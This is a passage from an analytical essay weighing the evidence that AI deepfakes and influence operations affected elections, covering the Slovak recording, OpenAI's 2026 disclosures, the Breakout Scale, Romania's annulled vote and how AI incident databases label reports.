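Smer won about 23 percent of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18. If the two parties had otherwise tied, about one voter in forty would have had to switch directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to produce that margin. According to The Times, much of the suspicion about the recording came from exit polls, which had put Progressive Slovakia several points ahead.

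De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, gave a simpler reason for the gap between the exit poll and the count: distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Valášek told The Times much the same, adding that many of them thought the vote would be rigged and the pollsters were involved. Moreover, exit pollsters question people who have already voted, so their poll would have counted any voters whom the recording had turned towards Smer. The recording could have widened the gap by making Smer voters refuse to answer, but that would have lowered Smer's figure in the poll without adding to its votes.

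Any effect of the recording on votes would have to appear as a difference between the polls taken before 28 September and the result. Even this comparison is weak, because the ban on polling in the final 48 hours meant there were no polls between the recording's release and the vote, and pre-election polls also have trouble with people who refuse to answer.

De Nadal and Jančárik call the idea that a deepfake swung the election "reductive", arguing that Slovakia was already receptive to Fico's message and did not need a deepfake to elect him. Websites had spread pro-Kremlin stories there since at least 2010. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, more than half believed stories about election manipulation, and 69 percent thought that Ukrainian refugees received preferential treatment. Many Slovaks also feel an old cultural tie to Russia.

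This explains why Fico had a large following, but the tie to Russia was just as old in 2020, when Smer lost. Changes between the two elections are more likely explanations for its win in 2023. The coalition that replaced Fico collapsed in December 2022, and every party that had beaten him in 2020 did badly in 2023, according to the *Electoral Bulletins of the European Union*. Poland's Centre for Eastern Studies, OSW, credited the win to Smer's three years of work to rebuild its support and to its more radical rhetoric. The National Democratic Institute, in *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* (2023), called the victory "not entirely unexpected". These accounts can explain the result without a deepfake, but they do not show that the deepfake had no effect. Neither do De Nadal and Jančárik, who called for research into encrypted messaging and into politicians who spread fakes.

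### The best case that the recording mattered

The best argument that the clips had an effect concerns turnout. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of Demagog told The Times that even if the clips changed no minds, they may have brought opponents of Progressive Slovakia out to vote. Smer and Republika had warned such voters of a rigged election during the campaign, and the recording seemed to prove the parties right. Tódová expected readers of her newspaper to recognise a fake and Smer and Republika voters to believe it. A fake that convinces only one side's supporters cannot convert many voters, but it can give some of those supporters a reason to vote.

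The circumstances also made an effect more plausible. A week before the recording appeared, 30 percent of voters were undecided. Former politicians with their own followings shared the recording, and an unknown part of its audience was in closed groups. Milo called what his centre could see "the tip of the iceberg". A small shift in votes might have changed the government, though not the order of the parties. Fico's coalition took office with 79 of 150 seats and would have lost its majority with four fewer.

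But a belief that the vote is rigged can also persuade people that voting is pointless. Republika, which had pushed the rigging story as hard as anyone, won 4.75 percent and missed the threshold for parliament. Progressive Slovakia's own analysis suggested that it did better than Smer among late deciders. This analysis deserves some weight because a losing party has an obvious interest in blaming a forgery, and Valášek declined to. But it concerned undecided voters, so it provides little evidence about whether Smer's existing supporters turned out in greater numbers.

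A survey that interviewed the same people before 28 September and after the vote, and asked whether they had heard the recording, could test the turnout argument. Neither the alarmed nor the sceptical accounts cite such a survey. The recording quite possibly had some effect, but it looks unlikely to have decided which of the two parties finished ahead.

### Why the claim grew

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, asked why alarm about AI and elections had run ahead of the evidence. They proposed six causes:

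- industry, academics and experts make self-serving claims about the technology's power;
- computer scientists get more of a hearing on its social effects than social scientists do;
- bold claims win more attention than careful ones;
- politicians want to be seen to act, and may prefer the subject to harder ones;
- people feel that they must act before a new technology becomes entrenched;
- people who have watched technology do harm in fragile democracies are honestly worried.

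Their own evidence is a set of charts showing how often some 1,500 English-language news sources mentioned AI, elections and threats together. The share rose after 2022 and has recently declined. The rise would look the same whichever of the six causes produced it. For the causes, they relied on general research, such as studies in which novel and emotional claims spread further online. They did not interview editors or compare writers who had something to gain with writers who did not. They accurately called their list "possible reasons". Both also had an earlier position to defend, since they cite as their own a sceptical 2023 paper that Simon co-wrote.

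Of the causes that can be roughly checked against the Slovak record, novelty fits best. Kőváry Sólymos's article opens by predicting that the campaign "will make history", and The Times, CEDMO and others also presented the case as a first. One month before the vote, Fico posted a video calling Ukrainian soldiers "pure fascists". It drew tens of thousands of interactions, according to De Nadal and Jančárik, compared with fewer than 5,000 for Marček's posts of the deepfake. Wired, The Times and CNN all ran long articles about the deepfake that don't mention Fico's video. This is only one pair of videos, but it is what we would expect if journalists chose stories more for their novelty than their reach.

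Self-interest is easy to find among the people who raised the alarm, but it is harder to show that it shaped their claims. Three of the four witnesses at the Senate hearing where Colman testified ran companies in voice AI or deepfake detection (Iyer 2024, *Transcript*). The senators used their opening remarks to demand votes on their own bills, and Josh Hawley asked whether Congress would wait for "an electoral disaster" before acting. That looks like both political opportunism and fear of acting too late. Yet Colman, who had a product to sell, conceded that the foreign campaigns might not have changed any outcome, a caveat missing from The Dial's subheading. Demagog's staff had no detection product to sell, but they had spent the campaign checking audio without adequate tools, and that experience explains their alarm at least as well as self-interest does.

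The seven accounts also relied on the same small group of experts. Barca is the source for the audience figures in Kőváry Sólymos, The Dial and CEDMO. Milo is quoted in Kőváry Sólymos, The Dial and CNN. Hincová Frankovská is quoted in Wired and The Times and co-wrote the CEDMO article. Reset is a source for Bloomberg's account and part of Wired's.

Circular citation occurs when a claim looks well supported because several works cite one another or share one origin, though nobody has checked it again. The International Press Institute based *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse* partly on Kőváry Sólymos's findings. The magazine Transitions then republished the institute's text as *Deepfake Menace Hit Slovak Elections* (2023). The AI Incident Database counts both among its eleven reports on the case, although the second adds no new evidence. The German Marshall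 Fund's *Spitting Images*, a tracker of election deepfakes, covers cases with press coverage or fact-checks and uses the incident database as one of its sources. It describes the Slovak clips as "electoral interference". *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*, by Levine and Savoia of the fund's staff, had already used the case as a warning for American elections.

Claims also change when sceptics repeat them. De Nadal and Jančárik cite Wired for the view that Slovakia was a "test case" of AI-driven interference. In Wired, the European commissioner Věra Jourová, speaking before the vote, had applied the idea to Moscow's efforts to manipulate elections, and a Reset analyst had applied it to a new EU law on online platforms. Simon and Altay, relying on CNN and on De Nadal and Jančárik, wrote that social divisions, distrust and pro-Russian feeling "likely explain" both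 the recording's spread and Fico's win. De Nadal and Jančárik had presented those factors as neglected, but had not measured how many votes any of them accounted for.

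## Claims made by governments and AI companies

Journalists could trace the Slovak recording no further than a private Telegram account. Governments and AI companies can often see more. An AI company can read what its users typed, see where they connected from and search its records for similar accounts. A government can demand payment records, intercept messages and order a platform to hand over data. Their reports therefore contain evidence that no newspaper could collect, but readers have to take much of it on trust. Nobody outside OpenAI can look up the accounts behind one of its reports, whereas anyone could compare the fake Connolly broadcast with what the real candidate was saying that day.

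### Seven journalists who did not exist

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes two influence operations, or covert, coordinated efforts to shape opinion. The first, which OpenAI called Bogus Bylines, was an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists. In the second, Dark Clark, Russian operatives ran a fake think tank in Latin America.

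OpenAI could see the Iranian articles being prepared. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the users wrote mostly in Persian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They asked ChatGPT to improve long articles, prepare pitches to editors, draft internal reports and write batches of social media comments. OpenAI then found almost 100 articles under the false names in roughly a dozen outlets. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company as saying these were "published or syndicated", so the total may count copies of the same article.

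Outsiders can check this part of OpenAI's account because the seven fake authors' names are public. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* identifies an article by "Noah Lamington" about a revolt in Israel's parliament, and others by "Sophia Gonzalez" and "Ericka Feusier". NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors on one site, the Middle East Monitor, which has since taken down the author pages. That would be about a fifth of OpenAI's total. But NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also names Daily Kos, a progressive American site. One of the fake authors posted there in a community section that is open to anyone and that staff do not review beforehand, so no editor was deceived into publishing the post.

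Two weeks later Ahmed described the operation as "fabricated news stories" for which ChatGPT had written the copy. Neither claim quite matches the more detailed accounts. The articles' authors were fabricated, but an article under a false name can still be largely true. OpenAI described users who polished long articles with ChatGPT, so people may have written the drafts. Ahmed was discussing the approaching American midterms, but most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran, and only a smaller share of the comments dealt with American politics.

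OpenAI had to infer the rest, including who was responsible. It thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but could not identify the firm or its client. The Jerusalem Post's headline nevertheless blamed "Iran", much as retellings of the Slovak case presented a suspicion about Russia as fact.

Evidence about readers is weaker still. One outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram. Those figures show its potential audience, and an outlet that size can easily publish an article that only a few hundred people open. OpenAI could count reactions, and it found few to either the articles or the comments. It could not see whether the articles changed any reader's mind.

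OpenAI had the operatives' own reports to their bosses, an unusual source of evidence about the effect. But the operatives had reason to exaggerate. OpenAI found that both groups used questionable or deceitful methods to inflate their results, and that the Russians sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

In the disclosure's most striking claim, according to NPR, Russian operatives reported that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet had reported such an event at one school. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. The press reports confirm the event and the politician's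 reaction, but the evidence that the Russians caused the event is mainly their own word. Their account is much stronger evidence if they described the plan before the event than if they claimed credit for it afterwards. OpenAI should be able to tell which they did, since it knows when each prompt arrived.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated the Iranian operation 4 and the Russian one 5 on a six-point scale. Nimmo proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) while director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social media networks, and later joined OpenAI. Nimmo argued that nobody can measure a change in opinion while an operation is still running, because investigators do not know what the operators wanted, they usually arrive late, and many other things affect opinion at the same time. They can, however, follow a message from one community to another, and a message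 has to reach people before it can influence them. Nimmo called the place where operators plant a message the insertion point, and its spread to new communities a breakout.

| Category | What puts an operation there | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters in 2017, which died within a couple of hours |
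| 2 | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | It breaks out on several platforms, but mainstream media do not pick it up | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory in its early days |
| 4 | Mainstream media report it | A false Iranian story about the Qatar World Cup, which Reuters briefly carried |
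| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | A claim that Google hid bad news about Hillary Clinton, which Donald Trump repeated in 2016 |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Russia's 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, after which its chair resigned |

An operation can move up or down the scale over time. Few stay long in category 3, because a story that spreads on several platforms soon attracts reporters.

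Low ratings on the scale are the most informative. A message that never spread beyond the accounts that planted it cannot have persuaded many strangers, so a well-founded 1 or 2 is good evidence against a large effect. But the reliability of a low rating depends on how thorough the search was, and Nimmo warned that investigators usually work from partial data. They would struggle to see chain emails and closed groups, both of which helped to spread the Slovak recording.

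A high rating shows much less. Nimmo described the scale as a measure of potential impact and gave the example of a policymaker who repeats an operation's message in a debate and has it rejected. Hostile coverage counts as a breakout just as friendly coverage does, since even a debunking can introduce the message to new people, so a fact-check can raise an operation's score. Johnson explains the two high ratings partly by the fact-checks and official denials that such operations provoke. One of these was Bolivia's denial of a fake recording in which a water company employee said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The denial shows that officials had noticed the rumour, but not how many people in La Paz believed it.

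A call for violence is enough to put an operation in Nimmo's category 6, even if nobody acts on it. In 2016 Russian operatives organised two opposing rallies in Houston and advised one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 came to oppose them, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still placed the operation in category 6, because an investigator who found it beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent.

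The Iranian operation's rating of 4 is also open to question under Nimmo's own definition. In 2020, Nimmo defined traditional media as newspapers, magazines, television and radio whose main business is not online publishing, and required the content to appear in their main form of publication. Many of the outlets reporters have named, such as Eurasia Review and Common Dreams, are websites. Under this definition, the rating depends on whether a newspaper printed one of the articles or a broadcaster aired one, although it would be reasonable to update the definition to count widely read websites as mainstream.

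### Where published operations fall

OpenAI has given low impact ratings to most of the operations it has disclosed. Its report *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024) covered five operations and rated none above 2. One of them targeted India's election, among other subjects, and drew so little engagement that OpenAI named it "Zero Zeno". A report that October covered attempts to influence elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union, and OpenAI said that none had gone viral, according to the American news site SAN. By October 2026 OpenAI had uncovered about 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and the Iranian and Russian ones were the first it rated as high-impact.

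Nimmo gave a reason for the low scores in 2024 in an interview carried by LAist. He said AI helps operators write more and translate better, but getting content in front of people in a credible way remains the hard part. The two operations of 2026 fit this explanation, since both used old methods to borrow the credibility of real outlets, schools or researchers. The fake think tank recruited Latin Americans who produced most of its original work and apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the workload. A score of 5 therefore describes how far the whole operation spread, and AI may have contributed little to that spread.

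The same caution applies to an earlier OpenAI disclosure, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), which exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 articles published there under expert profiles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* notes that OpenAI's models had not generated the website's content. The Russian operation did use ChatGPT, but that is a poor description of how the website deceived anyone.

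AI appears to have played a larger part in the Iranian operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write English that read as authentic, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. His judgement is plausible, and writing authentic English was one of the harder steps, but nobody has compared how often pitches written with and without ChatGPT were accepted.

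The published cases also do not show how common such misuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that they are its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. A company sees only its own users. Someone who runs an open model at home has no account for the company to ban, so the number of operations disclosed is a lower bound. That number can rise because misuse has grown or because the company has hired more investigators. Platforms' figures on the share of misinformation made with AI, by contrast, are measured against a total.

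### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's entire presidential election on 6 December 2024, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, had come first in the opening round on 24 November with about 23 percent, and the court had validated that round on 2 December. Two days before the annulment, President Klaus Iohannis had declassified notes that the intelligence services and the interior ministry had prepared for the Supreme Council of National Defence.

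The notes were mainly about accounts and money. The domestic intelligence service, the SRI, described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Almost 800 of them dated from 2016 but had been barely active until 11 November. According to the notes, one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. Influencers had also taken money to describe an ideal president under a shared hashtag, without naming a candidate or labelling the videos as adverts. Other users then put Georgescu's name in the comments.

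The notes also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, which the SRI thought required the resources of a state. The foreign intelligence service described Russia's hostile activity against Romania in general terms. None of this directly proved that Russia had run the TikTok campaign, and outsiders could not inspect the intelligence behind the notes.

The case for annulling Romania's 2024 presidential election rested on dormant accounts, hidden sponsorship and paid influencers rather than a deepfake, and all three tactics are older than generative AI. The court did object to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" in the campaign, but it did not identify any AI-made video, recording or text that had misled voters. It may have had TikTok's recommendation software in mind, since it also complained that the campaign had exploited the algorithms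 of social media platforms. Recommendation software is a kind of AI, so a database that counts any AI system could fairly list Romania as a case of people gaming a recommendation system. To show how much this mattered, an investigator would need TikTok's records of how many people saw the videos, and an estimate of how many would have seen them without the coordinated accounts.

Later inquiries revealed more about the campaign's funding than about AI. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payment for the hashtag campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition with its own candidate. The party said it had ordered a general campaign and somebody had diverted it to help Georgescu. The declassified notes had compared the same campaign to a Russian one in Ukraine. The party's role does not rule out Russian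 help, because an outsider could have taken over a campaign that Romanians had paid for, but it shows how a resemblance between campaigns can mislead an intelligence service.

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok the same month over its recommendation system and its handling of paid political content. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed the case in February 2025 and focused on coordinated comments and influencers recruited through intermediaries. Romanian prosecutors detained the businessman behind the TikTok payments that spring on suspicion of corrupting voters. In September they charged Georgescu over an alleged plan for violent unrest after the annulment, and described a Russian online campaign as its background. Neither criminal case depends on proof that AI-made content changed votes.

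In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, set out when a court may cancel an election, without ruling on the facts of the Romanian case. It warned against basing such a decision solely on classified intelligence, because candidates and voters cannot see or contest it. It also said courts should state precisely which violations occurred and how they could have affected the result. The Romanian ruling included no estimate of how many votes the TikTok campaign had changed.

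If the campaign for Georgescu was a covert operation, it would belong in category 6 on the Breakout Scale because it triggered concrete action by a state. Had the court let the runoff go ahead, the campaign would have scored lower, even though the same videos would have reached the same first-round voters with the same effect. The rating would therefore mostly reflect the court's decision. The claim that "AI interference annulled an election" attributes a proven consequence to an unproven cause, and the size of the consequence makes the cause sound better established than it is.

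### Who gains from a disclosure

Romania's authorities had reasons to blame foreign interference. The sitting prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, had missed the runoff by fewer than 3,000 votes, so an annulment gave the governing parties a second chance. A hidden foreign campaign was also a less embarrassing explanation for the result than their own unpopularity. The intelligence services, too, had to explain why they had not warned the public before the vote. These motives do not make the claims false. The SRI's account of the payments was specific enough for prosecutors to pursue, but outsiders could not test its vaguer suggestion that a state was behind the cyberattacks.

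AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down the misuse of their products. A takedown shows regulators and customers that a company is vigilant, and the vigilance looks more valuable if the opponent seems dangerous. But a company that sells a chatbot also wants misuse of it to appear harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) claimed in its subheading "no significant audience increase due to our services". To establish this causal claim, OpenAI would have had to know how large the audiences would have been without ChatGPT. The low engagement it reported makes the claim believable, since an operation with hardly any audience cannot have gained much of one from AI.

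OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that probably originated in China, some of which tried to stir up opposition to data centres. OpenAI needs data centres for its business, so it gains if readers associate opposition to them with Beijing, even when the operation itself fails. The operation did fail, going by the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, which says that it "achieved basically nothing". The evidence that the accounts existed may be sound, but it does not show that Americans who object to a data centre in their town got the idea from China.

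A disclosure deserves more weight when it goes against the interest of whoever makes it. The ratings of 4 and 5 undermined the reassuring account OpenAI had given since 2024, as did the finding that legitimate outlets had published articles polished by its own product. OpenAI also played down AI's role, writing that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". This claim is convenient for an AI company, but the details support it, at least in the Russian case.

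The best reason to use these disclosures, despite the suspicion about them, is that they are often the only direct evidence. The first Bogus Bylines article appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, so editors and readers had 15 months to notice that the authors did not exist. A sceptic who ignored company reports because of the companies' motives would have seen only seven plausible bylines. Romanian voters, likewise, could see the TikTok videos but not the payments behind them.

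Companies and governments can also make their claims easier to check without opening their files. OpenAI published the false names but did not name the outlets, according to Antoniuk, and reporters found several of them within days. Another company's records are an even better check. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes Iranian accounts that wrote articles and comments on the American and British elections. Microsoft had already reported some of the websites, and Meta confirmed an Iranian connection to an Instagram account after OpenAI shared what it knew. The companies were following one another's leads, but Meta could examine account data that OpenAI did not have, so its confirmation is stronger evidence than a newspaper's summary of OpenAI's report. Meta confirmed only who ran the account, however, and DiResta (2026) makes clear in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that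 whether such campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question.

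## How incident databases take in and label reports

News stories, fact-checks and company disclosures often end up in incident databases, where researchers and officials look for evidence. Three public databases cover AI incidents of every kind: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed 9,705 entries from the three, all based on published news reports. A fourth, the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, covers only politics. None of the four sends out investigators, so an entry can be more reliable than the articles behind it only if somebody rejects weak articles or words their claims more carefully.

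### One adequate source

Anyone may submit an article to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether it becomes an entry. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, and learned from the database that most contributors send in articles they happen to have read. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents listed in May 2024. Daniel Atherton, who is also an editor, had submitted 149 of them.

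Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the current rules. An editor first saves the article as a report, then either attaches it to an existing incident or writes a new one. A new incident has to pass five tests:

- the source describes a specific event, as opposed to a trend or a general risk;
- the source establishes that AI was involved, even if nobody knows which model;
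- the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI;
- a person, institution or social system suffered harm, or nearly did;
- at least one source supports the essential facts.

A near harm counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage. In one of the guide's examples, a bank employee stops the victim of a voice-cloning scam from sending the money.

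The last test sets the standard of proof, and a single source can meet it. Editors check that the source supports the entry but not that the source is right, and Atherton and McGregor write that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". The rules are otherwise sensible. Editors have to open the source and confirm that it attributes the content to AI, since some articles only suspect AI or describe digital editing. Editors are also advised that a detection tool's score may not be enough to present AI involvement as fact, and these tools do flag many genuine clips.

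The rules also exclude misleading AI-made memes, attack images and ordinary campaign material unless they have a documented bad consequence for a person, an institution, the political process or what the public can know. One of the guide's examples of a qualifying case is a false AI-made video of a candidate that circulates and prompts an official complaint. Catherine Connolly's case was almost exactly like this. She complained to Ireland's electoral commission about a "disgraceful attempt to mislead voters", according to the BBC's *'Disgraceful' deep-fake AI video condemned by presidential candidate* (2025). Under this rule, an editor could accept one video and reject an equally deceptive one because only the first video's target complained.

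### What "reportedly" promises

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both list the Connolly video. The AI Incident Database titles it "Purported Deepfake Mimicking RTÉ Broadcast Falsely Announced Irish Presidential Candidate Catherine Connolly's Withdrawal". Its human editor stated that the announcement was false, which anyone could verify, used "purported" to hedge the claim that the video was a deepfake, and made no claim about its effect. The OECD title, "AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election", presents an effect on the election as fact.

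Under the guide, editors write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" when a claim comes from a source or a pending lawsuit. They state an event directly once the institution responsible has admitted it or a court or regulator has made a formal finding. A title without a qualifier should therefore rest on an admission or a formal finding, but many election titles do not. The AI Incident Database's *Electoral integrity* page, which groups entries by the interest harmed, links to an entry about deepfakes "Circulating and Eroding Electoral Integrity" before South Korea's 2024 legislative election. The title has no qualifier, and the entry has one report.

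When cautious words do appear, it matters which claim they qualify. The title of another entry describes three Russian campaigns as "Reportedly Disrupting German Federal Elections" in 2025. According to its description, researchers thought the campaigns sought to erode trust, and the German domestic intelligence agency considered their scale unprecedented. Neither the aim nor the scale shows that the campaigns disrupted the elections. Readers can tell from "reportedly" that the database did not establish the disruption, but they may also infer that somebody else did. In a third title, a "Purportedly AI-Generated Video Allegedly Depicts" Martin Luther King Jr. supporting Donald Trump. "Purportedly" is useful, but "allegedly" is unnecessary because anyone who watches the video can see whom it depicts. Readers who meet such words everywhere will stop noticing the ones that matter.

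So "reportedly" means that at least one published source made the claim, whether that source was a police finding or a columnist's guess. The number of attached reports is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because some reports add none. For example, the AI Incident Database files the article about the British election watchdog's deepfake detection system under the Connolly video, although the watchdog's chief executive had only cited the video as a warning.

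If later reporting undermines a claim that AI was involved, the guide requires editors to revise the record to show the doubt, and they may reclassify or remove the entry. They have revised the entry on Turkey's 2023 election, whose title is now much more careful than in the older copy. But Atherton and McGregor prefer to clean up old entries in planned batches, and the guide dates only from October 2026, so many titles still follow older practices.

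### What the editors say they cannot know

Paeth and colleagues, including the two who wrote the guide, described their difficulties in 2025, when the database held a little over 750 incidents. One is that many incidents have no clear beginning or end. Their main example is a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm helped to wrongly accuse families of tax fraud. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty component came into use, and the harm to families whose children went into foster care did not stop on any particular day. Disinformation campaigns also lack clear boundaries, since false stories change as they spread across borders. Journalists often merge these stories into one larger narrative and leave out the details that a database editor would need to separate them.

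The database needs a date for each incident, and some dates look more exact than the evidence supports. A deepfake pornography case involving Cara Hunter, a Northern Ireland politician, is dated 15 April 2022, although the description places it only "sometime in April". The entry on the Slovak vote-rigging recording is dated October 2023, but the recording appeared on 28 September and the vote was on 30 September. Sorting entries by date therefore places the recording's alleged influence after the election.

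The database also includes cases of harm to society as a whole, which its editors say are perhaps the most difficult to analyse and compare. Paeth and colleagues discuss an entry in which YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to users who already doubted an election's legitimacy. They were unsure whether any of those users had suffered direct harm, but they saw a considerable danger to society if one accepts that polarising political discussion is itself a harm. The harm in an entry like this depends on a judgement about what counts as harm, and nobody has observed it independently of that judgement.

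The cause may be impossible to establish. Editors may not have the model's configuration, the logs or the number of people exposed. Sometimes the company does not have them either, because somebody failed to record them or destroyed them. Even with full records, the claim that AI caused a harm depends on what would have happened without it. Paeth and colleagues accept that this may be unknowable, yet it is the third of the five tests. The test is especially hard to apply to elections. Turkey's most damaging video of 2023 needed only ordinary editing, so it is fair to ask of any deepfake whether a cheapfake would have deceived the same people.

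One classification scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records uncertainty by marking each judgement as "known" or "potential", but in 2025 it covered only 188 incidents. It was also designed to explain technical failures, whereas software that produces a deceptive deepfake is usually working as its user intended. A second scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covered 214 incidents and separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. Lost trust in an election is intangible, and Paeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether such harms occurred or merely could have.

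They argue that uncertainty is no reason to stop collecting incidents, since aviation and cybersecurity have useful reporting systems despite it. This is a fair defence of keeping records, but the comparison makes AI incident reports seem better supported than they are. Air accident investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders, whereas editors of AI incident databases usually work from press articles.

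### Incident 674

*Incident 674* in the AI Incident Database, dated 14 March 2024, has nearly all of these difficulties. According to its title, AI disinformation and deepfakes "Erode Trust Across More Than 50 Countries". The entry rests on one Associated Press article. It is deliberately a composite, since according to an editor's note it is for collective reports that survey AI disinformation campaigns worldwide.

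The description includes evidence from five countries (the United States, Moldova, Slovakia, Bangladesh and Taiwan). Commentators often say that more than 50 countries voted in 2024, so the number in the title is probably the number of countries holding elections, not the number where AI had eroded trust. The description cites no survey of trust in any country to support its claim that the fakes have "already eroded trust in elections".

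The page then lists developers, deployers and harmed parties in a single sentence that opens with the word "Alleged". The developers are OpenAI, Google and "Deepfake creators". The deployers are the Russian government, the Chinese Communist Party, political operatives and political consultants, and the harmed parties include voters, "Public trust" and "Democratic integrity". "Alleged" therefore applies to 13 parties and to claims of very different strength. The description does not connect OpenAI or Google with any of the five countries. Current rules forbid editors from inferring a developer from how common its products are, but a search for OpenAI still returns this entry.

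MIT adds another set of labels to the database's reports, using a language model to classify incidents by cause and severity. The model labeled the main cause of Incident 674 as "AI", although the database entry lists governments and consultants as having used the AI.

An editor following the 2026 guide would probably treat the Associated Press article differently, because the guide presumes against aggregate claims that can't be broken down into identifiable events. The editor could record the article as an "issue", the database's term for what the OECD calls a hazard, or attach it to the existing separate entries for the Slovak recording and the fake Biden robocall. The database currently has all three entries.

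A few composite entries can also account for most of a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Their software estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of those conversations must come from three composite entries, since the other nine entries were six individual cases and three reports of safety tests.

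### Language models as editors

At the OECD monitor, software makes the decisions that people make at the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps in use since November 2024:

1. A news service called Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event. It passes on those tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 events a day.
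2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant on the basis of a short summary. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models repeat the sorting on the full text of each article. If the articles point to a different label from the event's, the most common label wins.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the type and severity of harm. It works from three articles, chosen by the ranking of their outlets.
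5. The software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with one of them.

Between 10 and 30 events a day remain after this process. The vote among articles protects against a model misreading one of them, but not against several articles sharing the same mistake or reprinting the same agency story. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and far more capable ones have appeared since. A better model would misread fewer articles but would still rely only on what they report.

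The OECD says it "does not independently verify" the accuracy of the material in its incident database, and every entry carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. A writer who cites an entry as the OECD's finding that harm occurred is therefore claiming more than the OECD does.

The published method describes no human review before an entry appears and no procedure for withdrawing one. The software writes the summary when it creates the entry, and it adds articles for only four days after an event. It is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event. A fact-check that takes a week may therefore become a new entry, while the original summary stays unchanged.

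### The Talarico advert

In spring 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released an AI-made video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. A Reuters article of 28 March, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, describes a fake Talarico standing in front of a Texas flag and calling radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. An OECD entry with the same date, *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns*, names the same committee and covers the same kind of advert.

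| | Reuters article | OECD monitor's machine-written entry |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | The video had a small "AI-generated" label, and the committee defended it | The committee is using AI-made deepfakes |
| Content | Talarico recites posts that he wrote years ago | The adverts "misrepresent candidates and spread misinformation" |
| Deception | Experts "worry" that such videos could confuse or deceive voters | The videos lead to "voter deception" |
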